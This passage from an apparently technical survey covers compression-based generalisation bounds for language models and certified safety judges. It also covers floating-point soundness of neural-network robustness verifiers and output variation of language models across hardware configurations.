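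Finzi and colleagues tightened this bound by taking the variance of the loss into account. They applied it to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and to the Pile, the text collection on which they were trained. They used checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This has no upper limit, so the bound covers a smoothed model, which mixes in a small uniform probability for every token. With N parameters of b bits each, D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the bound is

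measured loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap,

where C is approximately (N/D) · b ln 2 and Σ measures how much the loss varies. The √(2C) term comes from smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 3-bit weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The measured loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), comparable to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The four terms added to it are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, which sum to 1.8 nats. The resulting bound of 3.8 nats is comparable to choosing among 45 tokens, which is loose but far better than guessing among 50,000. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, larger models get tighter bounds because their loss varies less and quantisation harms them less. The bound applies to the smoothed, quantised model, not to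 the original.

Bits per parameter are still a crude measure of what a model has learned. A billion-parameter model trained on three sentences contains very little information, yet 4-bit quantisation still produces a file of four billion bits. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe the training process instead of the weights:

1. A student model generates candidate batches of text from its own distribution, using a random seed that the decoder also has.
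2. A teacher model trained on real data picks one candidate, by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The code records which candidate the teacher picked, and the student trains on it.
4. These steps repeat until training ends. The decoder, which never needs the teacher, regenerates the chosen batches and repeats the student's training.

Each step takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, so it takes few when the two models nearly agree. For language models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the total is around one bit per parameter. In the formula above, going from four bits per parameter to one would reduce the main term from about 1.5 nats to 0.4. Qiu and colleagues report tighter bounds than those from an idealised 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy. They also found that, at equal loss, larger models had shorter codes. When they trained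 a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass, because further passes raised the code-length term by more than they lowered the training loss.

This bound covers the student, not the teacher, and again limits a smoothed loss per token. Qiu and colleagues calculated the code length without producing the code, because the time needed to find the right candidate grows exponentially with the disagreement between the models. The scheme also assumes that the decoder can repeat the student's training exactly. In floating-point arithmetic, adding numbers in a different order could produce a different student, and the recorded choices would then refer to different candidates.

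### A four-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement

Language models can also learn by generating answers that a program checks, for example by running code against tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of models trained in this way. Accuracy is easier to interpret than loss per token, but the model's answers are themselves random. The researchers separate this randomness from the model by adding independent noise to every token's score and choosing the highest total. With the right noise distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. The answer then depends only on the prompt, the noise and the model, and the usual argument applies. With m prompts and n answers to each, their lower bound on true accuracy is

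measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (|h| ln 2 + 2 ln|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

The length |h| covers only the changes that training made to Qwen3.5-4B, an existing model with four billion parameters. The usual way to keep such changes small is LoRA, which freezes the model and trains an adaptor. The adaptor is a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to each large weight matrix. Even the smallest standard LoRA adaptor is too big. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a blog post by the same researchers (ddkang), gives a budget of a few kilobytes, less than a five-hundredth of that adaptor's size.

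Zhu and colleagues therefore train a teacher with a full-sized adaptor, train a student with a far smaller adaptor to imitate it, and round each number in the student's adaptor to one of five values. This procedure is valid because the theorem, as in MLCert, assumes nothing about training. Training the small adaptor directly by reinforcement learning lowered the bound by 15% on average.

The tests covered mathematics (456,285 prompts), programming (504,885), general knowledge (438,908) and translating questions into database queries (2,544,390). With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the original Qwen model. Outside database queries, the penalty for generalising to new prompts was 7 to 8 points, which for the mathematics data corresponds to roughly 6,400 to 8,400 bits, or about a kilobyte.

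A plain test set would give a better bound here. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues estimated training accuracy from a random sample of 4,096 prompts, and their formula gives a sampling correction of 2.2 points. Holding the same number of prompts out of training would have given a total margin of about 1.9 points. The test-set bound would also have covered the teacher, whereas the students keep only 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

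### Safety judges described in 80 bits

Compression has gone furthest in the work of Lamb and colleagues on safety judges, language models that decide whether another model's output is safe. They call their bounds certificates. Let x be a prompt, y the response of a fixed generator G, and z\*(x, y) the correct label, safe or unsafe. The certified risk of a judge h is

R_G(h) = E[ loss( h(x, y), z\*(x, y) ) ],

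averaged over prompts from a fixed distribution and responses from G. Lamb and colleagues certify both the error rate and the Brier risk of the judge's stated probabilities.

They started from five existing judges in the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and adapted each to four benchmarks. The original judge stays frozen and is part of the decoder, as are the rules for expanding and applying the adaptor. Only the adaptor and the settings chosen using the data count towards |h|.

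This is legitimate only if the frozen judge does not depend on the certification examples. If its developer had trained it on them, the certificate would be invalid, however few bits the adaptor took. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap, but an outsider cannot rule it out, because two of the benchmarks date from 2023, before either family of judges was released.

The adaptor changes a weight matrix W₀ to

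W₀ + UΣ( v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ )Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W₀. The matrices Pᵢ are random but can be regenerated from a seed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the matrices in a layer share. With u = 1, an eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard with 32 layers has 32 trained numbers.

The adaptor's 32 numbers take 64 bits at 2 bits each. In the existing version, every layer also has its own 16-bit scale for turning the 2-bit codes into weights, which adds 512 bits for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues' version, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for all the layers, which reduces the total to 80 bits.

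The saving matters most on small samples. Suppose a judge errs on 15% of 792 certification examples and δ is 0.05. Ignoring a few bits for the seed and similar details, the error bound is about 34% with 80 bits and about 65% with 576 bits, which is worse than random guessing between two options. Standard LoRA adaptors took 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the largest benchmark, and their certificates were all vacuous.

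The table gives results for the largest Qwen3Guard judge, which had the tightest error-rate certificate on three of the four benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the judge's reported test errors, using the KL form of the test-set bound with the same δ of 0.05.

| Benchmark | Certification examples | Test examples | Test error | Certificate | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 196 | 15.8% | 36.0% | 22.8% |
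| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 336 | 14.3% | 26.5% | 19.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 1,925 | 15.1% | 17.8% | 17.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 33,396 | 16.2% | 16.9% | 16.7% |

The certificates on the two large benchmarks are tight for bounds computed from training data. The test-set bound is still tighter on all four benchmarks, and on Egida it is 13 points tighter with a quarter as many examples. However, it requires additional labelled examples that were not used for training.

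The Brier certificates are weaker on small samples. On Egida, those for LoRA-GT range from 0.307 to 0.337. Lamb and colleagues count these as non-vacuous because they are below 1, but a judge that always answers 50% would do better, with a Brier score of 0.25. On BeaverTails, the certificates range from 0.129 to 0.160, which is informative because it is below 0.25.

### More bits or fewer mistakes

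Shorter adaptors can make a judge less accurate. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT judges had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than standard LoRA judges. Most of the difference was present before quantisation, so it comes mainly from having so few trainable parameters.

The best number of bits depends on the sample size. For a judge with 32 trained parameters and a measured error of 15%, using 4 bits per parameter instead of 2 raises the certified error bound by about six points with 792 examples, but by only about 0.2 points with 300,567. Across 60 adaptors, rounding to 2 bits raised measured error by 6.5 points on average, and rounding to 4 bits raised it by 0.4. On average, 2-bit adaptors gave the tightest bounds on the two small benchmarks, and 4-bit adaptors gave the tightest on the two large ones.

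Lamb and colleagues reached the 6.5 points by searching for the scale with the smallest overall rounding error. This roughly halved the average damage at 2 bits, which was 12.5 points with a scale large enough that no weight fell outside the available range. With only three possible values, −1, 0 and 1 times the scale, a scale that large turns many small weights into zero. A smaller scale preserves more of them but cuts off the largest weights.

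Choosing a judge by its certificate can therefore mean choosing a less accurate one. For the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, the adaptor with the best certificate had a bound of 39.4% and a test error of 20.4%. The adaptor that did best on held-out validation examples had a bound of 56.8% and a test error of 16.8%. The difference in test error is about seven of the 196 test examples, so it may be partly due to chance. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the two selection methods gave similar test errors, 21.7% and 20.9%.

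### Certifying without held-out data

Like Bagnall and Stewart, Lamb and colleagues argue that computing a bound from training data saves scarce labelled examples. To test this, they held out between 0.1% and 50% of the examples and computed a bound from those. When they held out very little, the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter than the held-out bounds, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation.

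The validation bounds became tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds when about 10% of the data was held out on those two benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound stayed within three points of each other. For Egida, 10% is about 79 examples. Developers who can't spare that many labelled examples have a reason to prefer the PAC-Bayes certificate, but most who want a guarantee could probably find them.

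Lamb and colleagues also argue that validation bounds don't explain why a judge generalises, because two adaptors with equal held-out error get the same bound even if their lengths differ. This is a fair reason to study description length, but someone deciding whether to deploy a judge mainly needs the tighter bound.

Both kinds of bound require the generator's weights, sampling method and system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) to stay the same, along with the distribution of user prompts. The responses in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B and those in Aegis from Mistral-7B, both from 2023, so these certificates do not apply to a judge that monitors a newer model. The Egida responses come from a mixture of ten models, and that certificate does not apply to each of the ten separately. OpenAI Moderation contains only prompts, so its certificate does not concern a generator. After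 a change, a developer can recompute the bound for an existing adaptor by running the judge once over a labelled sample from the new source.

### A bound for unmodified networks that cannot be right

All of these recent bounds cover a compressed or distilled model. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, set out to bound the error of trained networks without modifying them, using only the training data. Their bound is the training error plus a penalty that depends on how the training images are distributed among 200 regions of the input space. They applied it to 30 networks, some with more than 600 million parameters, trained on ImageNet's 1,281,167 images. For one large image model with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%, their best bound was 30.0%.

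The penalty depends on the images, the regions and the chosen constants, but not on the network. With the simplest choice of regions, it is 36.65 percentage points. The memorising predictor makes no training errors, so the formula limits its true error to about 37%, but with ImageNet's thousand categories its true error would be about 99.9%. This predictor is a counterexample to the theorem, which explicitly allows the model to depend on the training data.

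The mistake is in a step of the proof that holds the trained model fixed and treats the training examples as independent draws. They are not independent given the model, because training used them to choose it. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to training error for the same reason. The step would be valid with fresh test data, but a test-set bound would then give a far smaller margin.

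A proof assistant would have rejected that step, because it requires a proof of independence and none exists. None of the research groups behind these recent bounds reports checking its calculation in a proof assistant. Such a check would be feasible for the description-length bounds, because FormalSLT already contains PAC-Bayes bounds for finite collections of models. The remaining work is mostly to prove that the code is prefix-free and that the bit count includes everything chosen after seeing the data. The check would still have to assume that the frozen base model is independent of the certification examples, since that depends on what its developer trained it on.

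## Real-number proofs tested against floating-point execution

An error bound computed from a program's measured mistakes covers that program, including its rounding. Researchers derive robustness proofs from the network's formulas instead, usually in exact arithmetic, so the proofs may not hold for the running program. Several research groups have found inputs for which a running network violates a proven guarantee. Others have developed proofs that account for rounding.

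### Robustness and average error

A classifier is robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if every input within distance ε of x gets the same answer as x. The distance measure determines which changes to x are within that radius. TorchLean's check of the small digit classifier limited the change to each pixel separately. With Euclidean distance, a radius of 0.3 on an image of 784 pixels lets one pixel alone change by 0.3, or all of them by about 0.0107 each.

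This definition of robustness does not depend on the correct label, so a classifier that answers "0" for every image is robust everywhere, though it gets most digits wrong. Low average error does not imply robustness either. A classifier with a true error of 0.1% could have a misclassified image within ε of almost every ordinary image, provided the misclassified images rarely occur in practice. Researchers therefore often report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have a robustness certificate.

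### Interval bound propagation on one neuron

The simplest way to prove robustness is interval bound propagation, which passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Take a neuron that computes

y = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1)

at the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.2, and suppose that each value may change by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The sum is smallest when x₁, which has a positive weight, is at its lower end and x₂, which has a negative weight, is at its upper end. That gives 0.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.9. The opposite ends give 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. So y lies in [0.9, 1.9], and the next layer takes this interval as its input. The network is robust at x if, after the last layer, the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

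These intervals are often wider than necessary. If two later neurons both copy y and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0. The interval calculation gives [−1, 1] because it treats the copies as independent. In exact arithmetic, the extra width can prevent a verifier from certifying a true property, but it cannot produce a false certificate. A verifier that computes in floating point also needs directed rounding to keep the exact result inside each interval.

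### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the real-number network, even though the verifier computes in floating point. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce. Directed rounding gives theoretical soundness, but they prove that it does not guarantee practical soundness, because interval bounds can miss the program's output when the verifier is not given the order in which the program adds numbers.

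Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with the numbers 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in 64-bit floats:

| Order of addition | Result with ordinary rounding | Interval with directed rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and both intervals contain it. But if the verifier adds the two ones first, while the deployed program adds them to 2⁵³ one at a time, the verifier's interval contains only the exact sum, and the program's output of 2⁵³ lies outside it.

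If the verifier uses the same number format and order of operations as the program, the program's value stays between the verifier's lower and upper bounds at every step, because rounding to the nearest float never gives less than rounding down or more than rounding up. An unknown order is much harder to handle. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, counting a + b and b + a as the same, and a layer may add hundreds. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness.

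Szász and colleagues tested existing verifiers on networks whose weights they had chosen to make the output depend on the environment in which the network runs. One network had an accuracy of 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. None of the verifiers was sound in every case. Because the networks were built to behave this way, the tests do not measure how often ordinary training produces such behaviour.

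According to Szász, the group has since written two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that can handle additions in different orders and bound the numerical errors in these networks. In February 2026 the group was still preparing this work for publication.

### False certificates from a verified certifier

Rounding had invalidated robustness proofs before. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard started from synthetic inputs and found examples that violated a complete verifier's claims about a network others had trained. A complete verifier never underestimates robustness in exact arithmetic. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported violations within the certified radius of unaltered test images. In the same year, Voráček and Hein showed that rounding can also invalidate certificates from randomised smoothing, which classifies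 many noisy copies of an input and derives a radius from the votes.

A complete verifier leaves no slack, so it is not surprising that a tiny rounding error can make it wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether a more cautious method has enough slack to absorb the rounding. Lipschitz certification uses the margin m(x), the lead of the predicted class over a competing class, and a constant L that limits how fast the margin can change:

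|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

If m(x) is greater than Lε for every competing class, the prediction cannot change within distance ε. For example, with a margin of 2 and L = 5, x is robust for any radius below 0.4. L must hold across the whole input space, so it usually overstates how much the margin can change near a particular image.

Murray tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has a machine-checked proof. It computes in exact fractions and makes no rounding errors of its own, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. The tests used three networks, all run in binary32, which classified digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

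The first search looked for any false certificate and stopped after finding 30 for each network. Their radii were tiny, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and shrank as the precision of the format increased. They ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic and from about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic.

The second search used unaltered test images and the radii at which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated the networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141). It considered only inputs that an ordinary image file can store, with 256 levels for each pixel. It found no false certificates. The search could have missed some, but for these networks the rounding errors are far smaller than the slack in most certificates.

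Murray then altered the weights so that the networks behaved almost identically in real arithmetic but had rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the program classified differently. The same was true of 204 certified images (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. These are minimum counts because the search does not find every exception.

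The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it does not check the size of the rounding errors. A test-set bound accounts for those errors. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the altered digit network's true error at 2.9%, provided nobody used the 10,000 test images to choose its weights.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

No increase in L can fix the certifier, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The floating-point program therefore has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps the constant for the real-number network and adds a separate bound on how far the program's output can deviate from that network's. This bound has to hold at every input in the ball of radius ε around x, since the certificate covers all of them.

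The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Bound the length of the vector entering the layer, for every input in the ball. For the first layer, this is at most ‖x‖ + ε.
2. Use this bound to check that no product or sum in the layer can overflow. If the check fails, the certifier refuses to issue a certificate, because the error formulas hold only for finite results.
3. Compute the layer's deviation bound from that of the previous layer, D_new = αD_old + β.

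The factor α is slightly larger than the maximum factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The term β covers the rounding errors that the layer itself introduces, and it grows with the size of the numbers and how many of them the layer sums. The program and the real-number network start from the same input, so D starts at zero.

At the last layer, the deviation bounds become limits on the error in the margin. Let m̂ be the program's margin, E₀ the limit on its error at x, and E₁ the limit anywhere in the ball. For every x′ in the ball,

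m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁ ≥ m(x) − Lε − E₁ ≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − Lε − E₁.

The proof goes from the program to the real-number network at x′, applies the network's Lipschitz constant, and returns to the program at x. Each switch between the program and the network adds an error term, so the certifier accepts x only if m̂(x) is greater than Lε + E₀ + E₁ for every competing class.

The certifier can often reduce the error terms by running the same weights in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. Comparing the two runs at x replaces the worst-case deviation with a measured one. The 64-bit run also shows how large the network's intermediate values are, and the certifier can extend those measurements to the whole ball.

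Rounding in the certifier's own arithmetic could also cause a false certificate, particularly when the certifier computes the spectral norm of each weight matrix M, which is the most that M can stretch a vector. An underestimate would make L too small. The certifier replaces M with MᵀM 12 times, squaring the spectral norm each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, which is never below that matrix's spectral norm, and takes 12 more square roots to undo the squarings. For a matrix with 512 rows, the first square root could be up to 22.6 times too large, but the 12 later ones reduce the error to less than 0.1%. Murray runs the multiplications in 64-bit floats and adds a proved allowance for their rounding. For CIFAR-10, the whole calculation took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions.

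### The cost of allowing for rounding

Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. It issued no certificates for the three altered networks at the standard radii, which is sound but unhelpful. The table gives the percentage of test inputs it certified on networks with ordinary weights. HIGGS is a particle-physics data set, and the EMNIST networks recognise handwritten letters as well as digits.

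| Network | Real arithmetic | Binary32, worst-case bounds | Binary32, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

CIFAR-10 loses 27 percentage points with worst-case bounds, and measurements recover about half of that. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture but loses only 1.2 points, so network size does not explain the difference. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, while Lε grows with the radius. The input bound is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the EMNIST network, so the average rounding allowance is slightly larger than the average Lε on CIFAR-10 but only 8%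 of the average Lε on the EMNIST network.

Width does matter when the task stays the same. As the HIGGS networks grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the penalty from using worst-case bounds rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points. With measurements instead, the penalty was at most 1.4 points.

The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. The error bound for a sum is useful only if the number of terms times the relative rounding error is well below 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with a relative error of up to 2⁻¹¹ the product is 1.5. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit, which would reduce the error. Murray leaves this case for future work.

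To Murray's knowledge, ERAN is the only other public verifier that is sound for floating-point execution and can handle networks of this size. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates when rounding was included. In binary32, ERAN's standard configuration verified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, so Murray compared the new certifier with a modified version of ERAN that undercounts rounding errors, which favours ERAN. On CIFAR-10, ERAN's verified robust accuracy in real arithmetic was 41.3%, compared with 36.0% for Murray's certifier. With rounding included, ERAN fell to 3.0% and Murray's certifier to 27.5%. On MNIST, ERAN stayed slightly ahead, with 96.7% against 95.3%.

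The tools certify slightly different properties. ERAN limits the change to each pixel, and Murray chose limits that fit inside the Euclidean ball used by Murray's certifier, which makes ERAN's task easier. But all five networks were trained with a method designed for Lipschitz certification, which probably helps Murray's certifier. Murray's certifier was also much faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

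Murray proved the theory in Rocq, taking some standard properties of spectral norms as axioms. The certifier that produced these results is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python that has not been formally verified. Its real-arithmetic part gives exactly the same outputs as Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on the three networks tested with both, and Murray audited the floating-point part. A bug in the Python code could still produce a false certificate, even if every theorem is correct.

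### Verifying the C code

Another approach is to give the network's program to a general software verifier, which reasons about the floating-point operations in the code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs, to test how well this works. Each program has a property that the verifier has to prove or refute. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

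One of the smaller programs tests whether SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), a function some networks apply between layers, ever decreases as x increases. In exact arithmetic it never does. In binary32, an input of 15 gives 15/16, or 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the larger input produces a number just above 16, where floats are twice as far apart as they are just above 15. The sum falls halfway between two floats and rounds up, which makes the denominator slightly too large and the result too small.

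Manino and colleagues know the right answer for most of the programs independently of any verifier. For functions of one variable, they tried every possible 32-bit input. Other properties hold or fail by construction. They also translated some problems from the neural-network verification competition into C. Of 208 properties that verifiers had refuted with real-number counterexamples, 206 were still false in the C version, where arithmetic is rounded. For the other two, none of the known counterexamples still worked.

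Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each program. On average, they gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. More than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. Most of these errors were false alarms, in which a verifier reported a violation that didn't exist. PeSCo declared faulty programs safe ten times, which is a more dangerous mistake.

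CBMC gave the most correct verdicts of any verifier tested, 371, but also gave 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and none incorrect. The researchers all help to develop ESBMC, though they ran its competition version unchanged. A common problem was that verifiers lacked definitions of functions such as the exponential. Supplying source code for these functions removed almost all the errors made by CBMC and Pinaka, but helped the other tools little or not at all.

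Size was a bigger obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about single layers but fewer than 10% in every category of whole networks, and no verifier solved any of the 35 problems about networks that estimate probability densities. Later versions of the verifiers have not improved steadily. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs correctly but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

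### Quantised networks as integer programs

A network that uses integers is simpler to verify in one respect. Integer addition is exact as long as nothing overflows, so the order of additions does not affect the result.

*Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes how to turn such a network into bit vectors for an SMT solver. The method multiplies each weight by 2^f and drops the fractional part. With f = 8, a weight of 0.3 becomes 76. The product of two B-bit numbers needs up to 2B bits, and adding h products needs log₂ h more. For 64 products of 8-bit numbers, 22 bits are enough to prevent overflow. The solver then searches for an input that violates the property, using the same integer operations as the program.

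A proof of this kind applies to only one number format, so each version that a developer deploys needs its own proof. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020) that robustness does not consistently rise or fall as the number of bits increases. A network can be robust at some input with 8-bit numbers but not with 10-bit numbers, or the reverse. The quantised network also may not be robust even if the real-number network is.

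*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the conditions on inputs and outputs are bit-vector formulas. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. For common real-number networks, verification is NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe to be easier. The report also gives three ways to simplify the solver's task, which together made robustness checks several orders of magnitude faster than with existing tools. For floating-point networks, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that polynomial memory is enough if the number of exponent bits is fixed.

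Another option is to prove that quantisation leaves the predictions unchanged. In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) present a mechanism that guarantees the same classifications as the original network while reducing computation by a factor of 3.8 on average. If the guarantee covered the two deployed programs, they would never disagree, and an error bound for one would apply directly to the other. But according to Murray, the analysis assumes that both networks run in real arithmetic, so rounding could still make them disagree.

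### Fixed-point controllers with a limit on rounding

Networks that control machines often output a number, such as a steering angle, rather than a label, and a small error in that number may be harmless. Existing safety proofs for such controllers usually assume real arithmetic but can tolerate a limited error in the output. In *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023) generate code that keeps the error within that limit.

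A fixed-point number is an integer with an implied binary point. If it has π fractional bits, dropping any bits beyond those causes an error of at most 2^(−π). For example, an input between −0.6 and 9.55 needs 5 bits for the sign and whole-number part, so a 32-bit number has 27 left for the fraction, and the error is at most 2⁻²⁷.

The tool Aster first uses intervals to find how many integer bits each value needs. It then chooses the fractional bits by solving an optimisation problem that minimises the number of bits while keeping the total error below the target. By the accompanying theorem, if Aster finds a solution, the code's output differs from that of the real-number network by no more than the target for every input in the given range. Adding p products takes ⌈log₂ p⌉ + 1 extra fractional bits to keep the accumulated error within the limit. Partial sums are allowed to overflow, because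 in standard integer arithmetic the overflows cancel if the final result fits.

One test case was a car controller with 500 hidden neurons and a target error of 0.001. Aster used between 18 and 34 bits for different values and took just under 50 seconds. Daisy, the existing sound tool, took more than 2.7 hours, and its code needed 178 machine cycles, compared with 27 for Aster's.

Lohar and colleagues tested 18 controllers with 60 to 44,545 parameters. With 32-bit inputs, Aster found a solution for 15 of them at a target of 0.001 and for 14 at 0.00001. Three controllers failed under every setting because the estimated ranges inside the network grew to around a billion. For one of these, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, narrowing one input range from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129] made the problem solvable.

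The optimiser also computes with limited precision. Lohar and colleagues rejected two widely used commercial solvers because their error tolerance, about 10⁻⁶, is larger than the rounding errors of 32-bit numbers, which are around 10⁻⁹. They instead used a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵, and that solver becomes part of the trusted base. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) has since addressed finite precision in controllers that must remain safe for an unlimited time.

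### Assumptions about format and order

Each of these methods is sound only for programs that match its assumptions about arithmetic.

| Method | Number format | Order of additions |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals with directed rounding | The same as in the deployed program | The same as in the deployed program |
| Murray's certifier | A known floating-point format, rounding to nearest and keeping subnormal numbers | Any order on paper; left to right in the Rocq proof |
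| Software verifiers | As declared in the C code | As written in the C code, if the compiler preserves it |
| Bit-vector solving for integer networks | The exact bit widths, scales and rounding steps of the program | Any, if no sum overflows |
| Aster | The bit widths that it assigns, dropping extra bits | Any, if the final sum fits |

Murray's certifier also requires activation functions that introduce no rounding. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition, but the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent do not. The theory does not cover fused operations or hardware-specific routines.

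TensorFlow replaces subnormal numbers with zero, which breaks another assumption, so Murray ran the test networks one operation at a time in NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing. A version of the theory for programs that make this replacement exists on paper, but Murray has not yet checked it in Rocq.

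## The same weights on different machines, and how an error bound carries over

Certificates that allow for rounding assume a particular number format and, in some cases, a particular order of additions. Either can change when a provider moves a language model to other hardware, updates a library or serves more users at once. Ordinary models then often produce different text, though their average accuracy usually changes much less. An error bound measured for a model on one machine can carry over to another if its outputs on the two machines rarely differ, which a developer can check without labelled data.

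### One model in twelve configurations

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models with seven or eight billion parameters in 12 configurations. These covered every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. The models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so in exact arithmetic each model would have produced the same text in every configuration.

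The experiment covered the formats binary32, which has 23 fraction bits, binary16, which has 10, and bfloat16, a common choice for language models, which has 7. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500 problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer.

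| Test and format | DeepSeek Qwen-7B | DeepSeek Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, bfloat16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24, binary16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24, binary32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, bfloat16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, binary16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, binary32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

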